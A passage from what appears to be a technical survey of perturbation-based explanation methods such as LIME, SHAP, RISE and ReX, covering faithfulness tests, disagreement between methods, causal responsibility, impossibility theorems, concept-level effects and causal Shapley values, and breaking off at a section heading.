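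Newer tests use models that behave differently in different regions, and LIME does worse on them, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed. Poor results are not always due to sampling noise. In the two-formula example from Amoukou and Brunel, if x_6 is equally likely to be positive or negative, the exact Shapley value of the locally inactive column x_3 is a quarter of what it would be if the formula that uses x_3 applied everywhere. Taking more samples would only bring the estimate closer to that value. Giving x_3 this credit is an error only if the question is about what happens with x_6 held fixed, so a benchmark needs to state the question as well as the answer.

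For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a test that also works with complicated models. Researchers plant a word in the training data so that it appears with one label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

An investigator who cannot retrain the model can still add a dummy feature, such as a column of random values that the classifier never receives. LIME or KernelSHAP should give this feature an attribution close to zero. The spread of its attributions over repeated runs shows how large an attribution can be from noise alone, and real features with attributions no larger than that should not be reported as important.

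Randomisation sanity checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, test whether an explanation changes when a researcher breaks the model. The researcher either replaces a neural network's weights with random values or trains a new network on shuffled labels. An explanation that looks much the same afterwards does not depend on what the network learned. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, guided backpropagation, a popular way of making sharp heat maps from a network's internals, failed both checks.

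LIME, RISE and Shapley values should usually pass this check, because they depend on the classifier's scores, which change when the weights do. The check is more informative for a trained mask generator like Dabkowski and Gal's, which would keep producing the same masks for a classifier with random weights unless someone retrained the generator. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

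### Tests without a known answer

For most black boxes nobody knows the right explanation, but attributions still imply predictions that can be tested. One such test removes random sets of parts from the input and compares the sum of each set's attributions with the resulting drop in the classifier's score. The average squared difference between the two is called infidelity, and lower is better.

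The method with the lower infidelity can depend on which sets of parts the test removes. For OR, occlusion gives A and B zero each, and Shapley values give them 0.5 each. If the test removes only one part at a time, the infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for Shapley values. If it also removes both together, and the three removals count equally, the infidelity is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for Shapley values. The infidelities for AND are the same.

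Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with deletion curves, which track the classifier's score as the investigator removes parts of the input, starting with the part the explanation ranks most important. This checks only the ranking, and a lower average score is better. If a classifier adds up three parts worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing them in the right order gives scores of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.375. The reverse order averages 0.625, and random orders average 0.5. An insertion curve instead restores the parts, most important first, so a higher average is better.

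A deletion or insertion curve is a bad result if it is no better than the average curve for random orders, so the random curve belongs on the same plot. These curves cannot show whether the sizes of the attributions are right, because they depend only on the order of the attributions, which stays the same if all of them are multiplied by ten.

The more serious weakness is that the score may fall because the altered input is off-distribution. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tries to address this. The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the features of every input in a dataset, removes, say, the top 30% from each, and trains a new model on what is left. Inputs with missing features are then no longer unfamiliar to the model. If its accuracy falls no further than it does after removing a random 30%, the method has failed to find features that matter for the task. A companion test keeps only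 the top features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them.

ROAR requires the training data and a new training run for every percentage tested, so someone who can only query a finished model can't use it. It also measures something slightly different, because a retrained model can compensate for a removed column, as in R-LOCO. Accuracy may then not fall, even though the explanation correctly gave the highest rank to the column the original model used. Accuracy can also stay high because the pattern of removed inputs reveals the class, as may have happened with Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels. ROAR is therefore better suited to comparing methods across a dataset than to checking one explanation of one black box.

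### When the method and the test share a replacement

If occlusion and the deletion test both use black squares, the first step of the test repeats a measurement that occlusion has already made, so a good result is almost guaranteed, at least at the start of the curve.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 3 and 1, and an image has two pixels with brightness 4 and 10. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 12, and blacking out the second lowers it by 10, so occlusion with black ranks the first pixel higher. A deletion test with black supports this ranking. With grey of brightness 5, replacing the first pixel raises the score by 3 and replacing the second lowers it by 5, so a deletion test with this grey supports the opposite ranking. Both sets of measurements are correct, but whether the first pixel matters more depends on which replacement colour is used.

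The remedy is to test an explanation with replacements that the method did not use, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they applied their masks with blur, a constant colour and noise. If the classifier's score drops sharply under several dissimilar replacements, the most likely cause is the loss of the original content. If it drops sharply only under the replacement that produced the explanation, the explanation probably describes the classifier's response to that replacement. Each test also needs a comparison region of the same size elsewhere in the image.

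Many explanations of photographs may fail this test, because LIME's rankings for ResNet-50 depended heavily on the fill colour in Jain and colleagues' experiment. If an explanation fails, the evidence is too weak to support a claim about the photograph's content, though the test can't determine which fill gave the better explanation.

The tests can also conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest on another. Reporting at least two tests is therefore safer, including any on which the explanation scored poorly.

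### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 22 said they almost always used more than one to explain the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree, for instance about which features mattered most or whether a feature counted for or against a decision. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and measured it across LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods.

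How often methods disagree depends heavily on the data and the measure:

- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This is a harsh measure, since two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. By rank correlation over all words, LIME scored 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods and KernelSHAP 0.2 to 0.4.
- On criminal-risk data with seven columns, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Pairs often shared many of their top five columns, but two random choices of five columns out of seven already share 71%.
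- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top superpixels in common. But two gradient-based methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the results settled and calculated exact Shapley values for the criminal-risk data. The methods more likely disagree because they measure different things. For example, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values can all be correct about an OR classifier and still give different numbers.

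When two methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests first checking that both explain the same score, using the same parts, then comparing their replacements and baselines and estimating the sampling error of each. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive. One could also compare the methods' definitions, since the effect of removing one part may differ from that part's Shapley value even when everything else is equal.

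Practitioners rarely make these checks. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Of the reasons participants gave, 33% were about a method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because an accurate explanation will look wrong if the model relies on something it shouldn't.

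The same study is often quoted for its finding that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or don't know how to resolve them. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they met the problem in their daily work. Seven had personal rules and five had no method, while the other two proposed measuring faithfulness. The group is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers suggest that such testing was uncommon in 2022.

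*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make explanations less confusing, but agreement produced by training is not evidence that the explanations are right. The approach also can't help with existing models.

### What to report

A developer can deliberately build a model that gives misleading explanations, so all of these checks assume a cooperative developer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for any study that relies on attributions. For a perturbation explanation, a shorter version would be:

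1. The model version, the input and the exact score, including whether it is a probability or a log-probability.
2. The parts, how they were chosen, and any smoothing or cut-off applied to the displayed map.
3. The replacement for removed parts.
4. The method, its software version and its settings, including the distance measure and kernel width for LIME.
5. The number of queries and runs, and how much the attributions varied between runs.
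6. For a surrogate, its error on new altered inputs and its prediction for the original input.
7. At least two tests of faithfulness, one of them with a different replacement, alongside the result for a random ranking.
8. Known problems that could apply, such as redundant parts or closely related columns.

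## What removing a part proves about the model

Even a stable explanation that passes every test of faithfulness can leave a reader unsure what it is evidence of. Its most certain part is the single measurement it is based on. If an investigator covers a dog's face with grey and the classifier's score for "Pomeranian" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the edit caused the fall.

A perturbation test can support a causal claim with much less evidence than is usually needed. Patients who take a drug may do worse than others because doctors prescribe it to the sickest. Severity is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A perturbation test has no confounders because the investigator alone decides what to remove and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The classifier can also score the same photograph with and without the removed part, whereas a drug trial compares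 group averages because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. If the classifier always gives the same score for the same input, two queries measure the effect of the removal exactly.

### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues make this precise by separating the true features of an object from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. A disease causes a fever, but in a diagnostic program the entered temperature causes the diagnosis on the screen. Suppose an investigator sets some columns T to the values x_T and lets the others vary as they normally do. The average score is then

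E[f | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where "do" marks values set from outside, and the average on the right runs over all rows of the data. The formula requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

A column's Shapley value can depend on which rows supply the values for removed columns. In one example, a model returns the first of two columns and ignores the second. The columns always match, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a row with 1 in both, averaging over values from all rows gives the second column a Shapley value of 0. Using only rows that share the kept values gives it 1/4, because a 1 in the second column reveals a 1 in the first. Each run still tests the model, but restricting the rows brings the correlation between the columns into the result.

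### The effect belongs to the whole edit

A causal effect is the difference in a model's output between two inputs. Removing a part usually means replacing it with something else, so the measured effect is the effect of that particular replacement. In the earlier two-pixel example, covering one pixel with black lowered the score by 12, and covering it with grey raised the score by 3. Both are real effects, but the pixel has no single effect that holds for every replacement.

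Replacing part of a photograph usually also makes the image off-distribution. Kelly and colleagues accept that this is true of virtually every altered image ReX produces. The drop in the Pomeranian's score therefore proves only that a grey square over the face lowers the score. We need more evidence to conclude that the face itself was raising the score, such as similar drops with several different fills.

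Chockler and colleagues defend one assumption behind these tests, that pixels do not cause each other. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but covering some of them leaves the others unchanged. Likewise, entering a new age in a table does not alter the education column, though the resulting row may not describe any real person.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

A method loses much more information when it averages many measurements into one number per part. For example, if we know only that A has a Shapley value of 1/2, we cannot tell whether removing A alone would lower the score to 0, as with AND, or leave it at 1, as with OR.

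Research on actual causation, which asks whether one particular event caused another, has long dealt with cases like OR. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the supposed cause. It breaks down for an election won by 11 votes to 0, since no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Simplified to classifiers whose parts don't affect each other, part A is a cause of the outcome if there is some set of other changes (possibly none) such that:

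- with those changes made, removing A undoes the outcome;
- with those changes made and A left in place, the outcome still occurs.

For OR, the other change is removing B. The outcome then depends on A, so A is a cause. The second condition excludes irrelevant parts. If a classifier computes A AND B and ignores C, removing B and C together undoes the outcome, but so does removing B alone, so C is not a cause.

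Chockler and Halpern then define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. Each part of an AND gets 1, and each part of an OR gets 1/2.

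These numbers measure how close the outcome is to depending on each part. They are not shares of the score, since the numbers for AND add up to 2. They require a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the label stays the same, so they don't reflect score changes that don't change the label.

ReX's "sufficient responsibility" instead depends on the size of the smallest sufficient set containing a part, which reverses the values for AND and OR. The table compares both measures when all parts are present, and also includes a classifier that needs any two of three parts.

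| Classifier | Score after removing A alone | Shapley value of A | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | ReX's sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

It takes both kinds of responsibility to tell all three classifiers apart. A report that gives "causal responsibility" without saying which kind could lead a reader to confuse AND with OR.

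### Causes in photographs

Calculating responsibility exactly takes far too many queries for a photograph, so ReX approximates it. Chockler and colleagues compared the result with other methods by restoring pixels to a blank image, in each method's order of importance, until the original label came back. These are the average shares of the image required on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) |
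|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's internals) | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels for every network, though it is designed to minimise the number of pixels, which is what the test measures. Chockler and colleagues give a general average of 3% to 5% of the image, but the averages for the vision transformer were 14% to 22%, depending on the dataset.

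Some photographs contain several regions that are each enough for the classifier to assign the label. Chockler and colleagues found four in a photograph of a starfish. The classifier's score therefore fell slowly as they deleted pixels in order of importance, averaging 0.32 of the original. For a photograph of a bison with only one such region, the average was 0.10. A deletion test would count the starfish explanation as worse, although the slow fall comes from redundancy in the photograph.

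Keeping the label is also a weak requirement. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if it keeps the label when everything else is covered, necessary if covering it changes the label, and complete if it is both. Across three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets that ReX found averaged about 4% of the image, while a complete set that also matched the original confidence took up about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label, but confidence fell from 0.6 for the whole image to 0.04.

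A sufficient set of pixels may stop being sufficient when more of the photograph becomes visible. In a picture of a ladybug, uncovering 10 to 20 more pixels changed the label from "ladybug" to a young newt, although the classifier labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". Kelly and Chockler showed only that the first set of pixels produces the label against a blank background.

Covering a complete set can show what the other pixels contribute. In an image of a colobus monkey, covering the set of pixels around the muzzle changed ResNet-50's label to "guenon", another monkey. Those pixels had determined the species, while the rest of the image was still enough for the model to label it as some kind of monkey.

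### Guessing how the model behaves nearby

Many people use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed slightly. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test. The user must decide from the attributions alone whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income.

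Two success rates measure how well any rule for choosing works. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always choosing the same answer gives 1 and 0. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and states that

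specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. No rule can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around the current one, and some of the baseline data lies outside the small range in question.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in the specified way within that range while following a different, fairly simple pattern outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

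A model that uses only income shows why the theorem holds. For such a model, completeness and linearity force income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's score is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the attribution is 0.2, whether the model's score rises, falls or stays flat near the applicant's income. A flexible model can always keep the average at 0.4 in each of these cases by changing how it scores people with very different incomes.

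This mismatch has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But a value near zero can also come from effects that cancel out when averaged.

### Evidence from eight datasets

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked a simple family of models, f(x) = ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models.

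They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, covering wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three contained small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of the input with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

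SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because both questions concern small changes. This version of LIME drew its samples close to the input, so the result may not hold for the default software. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The tabular results matter more, because the image tests used single pixels as features, and an investigator rarely needs to ask about a single pixel.

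SHAP compares an applicant's income with the incomes in the baseline data, but the test measured the effect of a slightly higher or lower income. SHAP's poor results therefore do not mean that its calculations were wrong.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model on that. For example, one can find out whether a 5% higher income would raise the score by entering a 5% higher income. Occlusion already directly tests what happens when a given replacement covers one part.

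Checking that a feature has *no* noticeable effect anywhere in a range takes more queries, as well as a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the investigator wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

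With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five queries have a 92% chance of finding it. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when features can act together. When ten pixels of a watermark are varied jointly, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to have a 90% chance of finding the effect.

The theorem leaves out several cases. If the model is linear, SHAP and most other methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and mask searches are not both complete and linear, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they may still fail. The theorem also does not cover parts that are only kept or removed, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values. AND and OR show that Shapley values can hide the answer in that case too.

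In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to other methods for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it lets a reader who already knows the explained prediction and the type of model rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. SHAP fails even this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for rows that share at least one value with that row. A deep enough tree can adjust those scores in tiny regions to keep the same SHAP values, whatever it predicts on a finite sample of other rows.

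SHAP becomes informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients become informative if they cannot change too abruptly from one point to the next. An Anchors rule that holds without exception is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but one that holds for, say, 99% of cases is not. So a measured effect is certain for the inputs someone ran, but extending it to other inputs requires knowing something about how simple or smooth the model is.

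*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper describes this result as complementary to that of Bilodeau and colleagues.

### A patch is not a concept

Even querying the model directly only tests the effect of changing particular pixels or words, while the person asking often wants to know about a concept. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on snow "husky", and covering the lower half with grey changes the label. The grey removed the snow, but also a large bright area, its texture, the dog's paws and the outline of its legs, any of which may have affected the label. Some snow may also remain in the background. Testing the effect of snow would require a photograph of the same dog in the same pose on grass.

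Medical signals raise the same problem. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, gives the example of a heat map that highlights the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The classifier may have responded to the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends where the wave ends. Covering the wave removes all three, so it cannot show which one the classifier responded to.

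A concept-level test changes the concept and measures the model's response. The causal concept effect (CaCE), proposed in 2019, is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

the average change in the model's output when concept C changes from c to c′ and everything that depends on C changes with it. The individual version makes the same comparison for one input. The difficulty lies in producing the changed input, since no simple operation on a text removes "poor service" or changes the writer's gender.

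For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. According to *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark showed that many popular explanation methods estimated the effects of these changes no better than a simple baseline that compares existing reviews. But the reviews were short, and a human rewrite only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different.

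Toker and colleagues instead generate artificial data in which they know every cause. One of their three datasets consists of job applicants' personal statements. A set of equations, with some random variation, determines each applicant's gender, education, work experience and other concepts. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then writes the statement from those values, an invented persona and a template. To change a concept, they keep the random factors fixed, set the new value, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same persona and template. GPT-4o runs with its randomness switched off, so differences between the two texts come from the intervention.

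They used these pairs to test explanation methods on five models. One measure is the error in the estimated effects, where 0 is perfect. The other is how often a method correctly orders two changes by their effect, where guessing would score around 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
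| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the network (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching means finding an existing text that resembles the original but has the new value of the concept, then comparing the model's outputs for the two. On CEBaB, rewriting had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB used as its standard of truth. The new benchmark may favour matching, because the matched texts come from the same artificial setup as the correct answers.

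Toker and colleagues also use the pairs to measure how strongly a model responds to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For a change of age in the job statements, the total was 0.36 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.91 for the true effect in the artificial world. They suspect that training after the initial stage made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. But GPT-4o had not been trained on this world, so it could not have learned how strong the effects were supposed to be. One exception to this low sensitivity was a dataset about violence against nurses, where GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model tested, with a total of 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48.

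A concept-level test still requires deciding what else should change with the concept. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's rating only through education, work experience and similar concepts. Regenerating a statement with a different gender therefore changes those too, and the measured effect includes them all. Swapping "he" for "she" in a finished statement keeps them fixed and measures a narrower effect. An auditor looking for direct discrimination may want the swap, while someone studying the full consequences of gender would want the regenerated text. For real texts, regeneration depends on assumptions about causes outside the model.

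### Same outputs, different mechanisms

All these tests relate inputs to outputs, so they don't establish how the model gets from one to the other. In *Position* (2026), Karimi separates the question of how a model transforms inputs into outputs from the question of how its internal mechanisms work.

In Chockler and Halpern's best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If an account records only that the bottle shatters when at least one of them throws, the result is an OR of the two throws, and both are causes. A more detailed account also records whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's never did, so his throw is no longer a cause, even though both accounts predict the same result for every combination of throws.

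Two classifiers can give the same outputs but use different parts of the input. For example, two programs may both return 1 if an input contains A or B, but one checks for A first and the other checks for B first, and each stops as soon as it finds one. When both parts are present, the first program uses only A and the second uses only B. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values still give them identical explanations, because their outputs agree on all four combinations of A and B.

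Some researchers require attributions to satisfy implementation invariance, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes as the principle that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions, however different their internals. Methods that only query the model satisfy it automatically, apart from sampling noise. To discover which computation produces the outputs, an investigator would have to observe or change its intermediate steps. Mechanistic interpretability does this for neural networks, and Karimi describes it as causal discovery on the model's own computation. However, a network can have billions of small components, too many for a person to follow.

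Networks can be equally accurate without giving the same outputs. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different random seeds were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. If the networks compute different functions, their explanations should differ, so this result does not establish a failure of implementation invariance, which the study suggests as a possibility. Perturbation tests can find differences between networks only on the inputs someone tries, so two networks that agree on 1,000 masked versions of one photograph may still disagree on another photograph.

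## Why the explanation does not show causes in the world

Imagine a lender that scores loan applications with the formula

score = 50 − 20 × (payday loan) + 2 × (savings in hundreds of dollars).

The first column is 1 if the applicant has an unpaid payday loan (a small, expensive short-term loan) and 0 if not. The lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. One applicant owes $800 on a payday loan, has $1,200 in savings, and scores 54, so the lender rejects the application.

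Someone might want to know what moved the score, what makes people like this applicant default, or what the applicant should change. Only the first question is about the model alone. Changing the payday entry from 1 to 0 raises the score from 54 to 74, so the entry lowered this applicant's score by 20 points, regardless of how payday loans affect people's finances.

### True features and model inputs

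The other two questions are about what Janzing and colleagues call the true features, rather than the values entered into the model. The entry in the payday column causes the score, but the payday loan itself may either cause default or only tend to accompany it.

Suppose the lender's records show that 30% of people with a payday loan default, compared with 14% of people without one. In one world, the payday loan's high interest uses up the money people need for their other debts. In another, people who lose their jobs take out payday loans and also default, and the payday loan makes no difference. If the lender does not record job losses, both worlds can produce the same table of data. Training on that table gives the same model and the same explanation. But cancelling everyone's payday loans would lower the borrowers' default rate to 14% in the first world and leave it at 30% in the second.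 No method that uses only the model and its data can distinguish the two worlds.

A feature can also be an effect of the label. In the earlier example, the disease causes the fever, so lowering a patient's fever does not cure the disease.

A feature that matters to the model may even have no correlation with the label. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of age in a loan model. Suppose savings depend on thrift and age, because older people have had longer to save. Suppose also that default depends only on thrift, which is unrelated to age. A good model would subtract the part of savings that comes from age, leaving a measure of thrift. Changing the age entry would then change the score, although people of every age default equally often. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. LIME would correctly list age as important to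 the model, but a reader who concluded that age predicts default would be mistaken.

The third question, what to change, has a different answer from the first. The edit that gave a score of 74 describes someone with no payday loan and $1,200 in savings. If the applicant pays off the loan from savings, $400 is left and the score is 50 + 2 × 4 = 58, which is still too low. Saving another $100 before paying off the loan would bring the score to exactly 60.

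### Two columns that always agree

Correlated features also cause problems in the Shapley calculation. It can fill in removed columns with values from all rows of the data (marginal replacement) or only from rows that match the kept values (conditional replacement).

The earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, in which two columns always agree and the model returns the first, shows where the difference comes from. For the row (1, 1), the average scores are:

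| Columns kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal replacement, the first column adds 1/2 whether it comes first or last, and the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever column comes first adds 1/2, so each gets 1/4, even though the model never uses the second.

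Marginal replacement seems clearly better here, but it gets its answer by running the model on the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. To see why that matters, compare four models that all return 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0):

| Model returns | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First column | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Second column | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
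| First AND second | 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| First OR second | 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

These models give the same output on every real row. Their conditional values are also the same, and their marginal values differ only because the models treat impossible rows differently. That difference could still matter later, for instance if a data-entry error or a change in the world meant the two columns no longer matched.

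### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of replacement a catch-22. Suppose a table's third column is the product of the first two. Marginal replacement keeps the first two values and takes the third from another row, so the product is almost always wrong. The model has learned little about such rows, but its scores for them affect the explanation. Developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe models that Slack and others built in 2020, which discriminated against a protected group on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

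Conditional replacement avoids impossible rows but requires a way to estimate the missing values for each of the 2^d combinations of kept columns. It can also give credit to columns the model doesn't use, which some researchers want. For example, if a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track race, conditional replacement can give credit to a race column the model never reads, which is a warning that the postcode may be acting as a proxy. But this credit would mislead someone trying to find out which columns the model reads.

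*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) argues that conditional values are unsound because they treat correlation as causation. In the two-column example, if the first column determined the second, one could give the first all the credit, for values of 1/2 and 0. If the second determined the first, the values would be 0 and 1/2. The conditional values of 1/4 each are the average of these two cases, as if each column caused the other. Rozenfeld considers the impossible rows created by marginal replacement a more practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

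The first half of this argument shows that conditional values can't be read as causal. They still correctly measure how much someone who doesn't know the rest of the row learns about the score from each value. The second half is too lenient. In the table of four models, collecting more data would not help, because no amount of it would contain the row (1, 0).

Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of replacement on linear models, and marginal replacement came closer to the right answer. But they defined the right answer for a column as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal replacement gives for a linear model, so the experiment could not settle which definition is better.

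*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between marginal and conditional replacement by purpose. Rozenfeld summarises its advice as using marginal replacement to explain a model and conditional replacement to explore relationships in the data. Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022) similarly holds that each suits a different question. Marginal replacement is the better choice for explaining what moved a score, with a check on how the model behaves on unrealistic rows.

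Neither marginal nor conditional replacement calculates what would happen if someone intervened on the true features. Researchers and software often call marginal replacement "interventional" because it sets some of the model's inputs from outside, but the name can mislead readers about what the method calculates.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do calculate it, by letting a change in one true feature affect the others as it would in the world. They define the score with a set S of features kept as

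v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do" now acts on the features themselves, and the remaining features respond.

In one example, the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many bikes people rent. Suppose a model ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals than average for each degree above the yearly average temperature, and 100 fewer for each degree below. On a winter day 4 degrees below the yearly average, it predicts 400 fewer rentals than average. Marginal replacement attributes −400 to temperature and 0 to season.

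Now suppose winter days average 10 degrees below the yearly mean. If season comes first in the Shapley calculation, it contributes −1,000, and the day's actual temperature then adds 600. If temperature comes first, it contributes −400 and season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −500 for season and +100 for temperature. Temperature now has a positive contribution because the day was mild for winter.

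Heskes and colleagues found this kind of difference with a real model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, but causal values gave different ones because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

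Two features may be correlated because the first affects the second, because the second affects the first, because a hidden factor affects both, or because they affect each other. Heskes and colleagues construct an example of each case, all with the same data distribution and a model that uses only the second feature. The first feature should get credit if it affects the second, but not if the second affects it or a hidden factor affects both. The data cannot show which case applies, so the investigator has to supply that information.

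Their method requires the investigator to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and decide for each group whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. It doesn't require a complete causal diagram. For the bike data, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then weather. The software assumed that the features jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution.

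A stricter variant counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the winter example, it gives −1,000 to season and +600 to temperature. Heskes and colleagues warn that its values can change sharply when a causal link with no effect is added. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the investigator declares that the first feature precedes the second, even though neither influences the other, the values change to 0 and 1/2.

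Causal Shapley values describe how the true features affect the model's prediction, but not whether those features affect the outcome. In the loan example, these values could show that losing a job lowers the score by reducing savings, but not whether payday loans cause default.

### When a model's response matches an effect in the world

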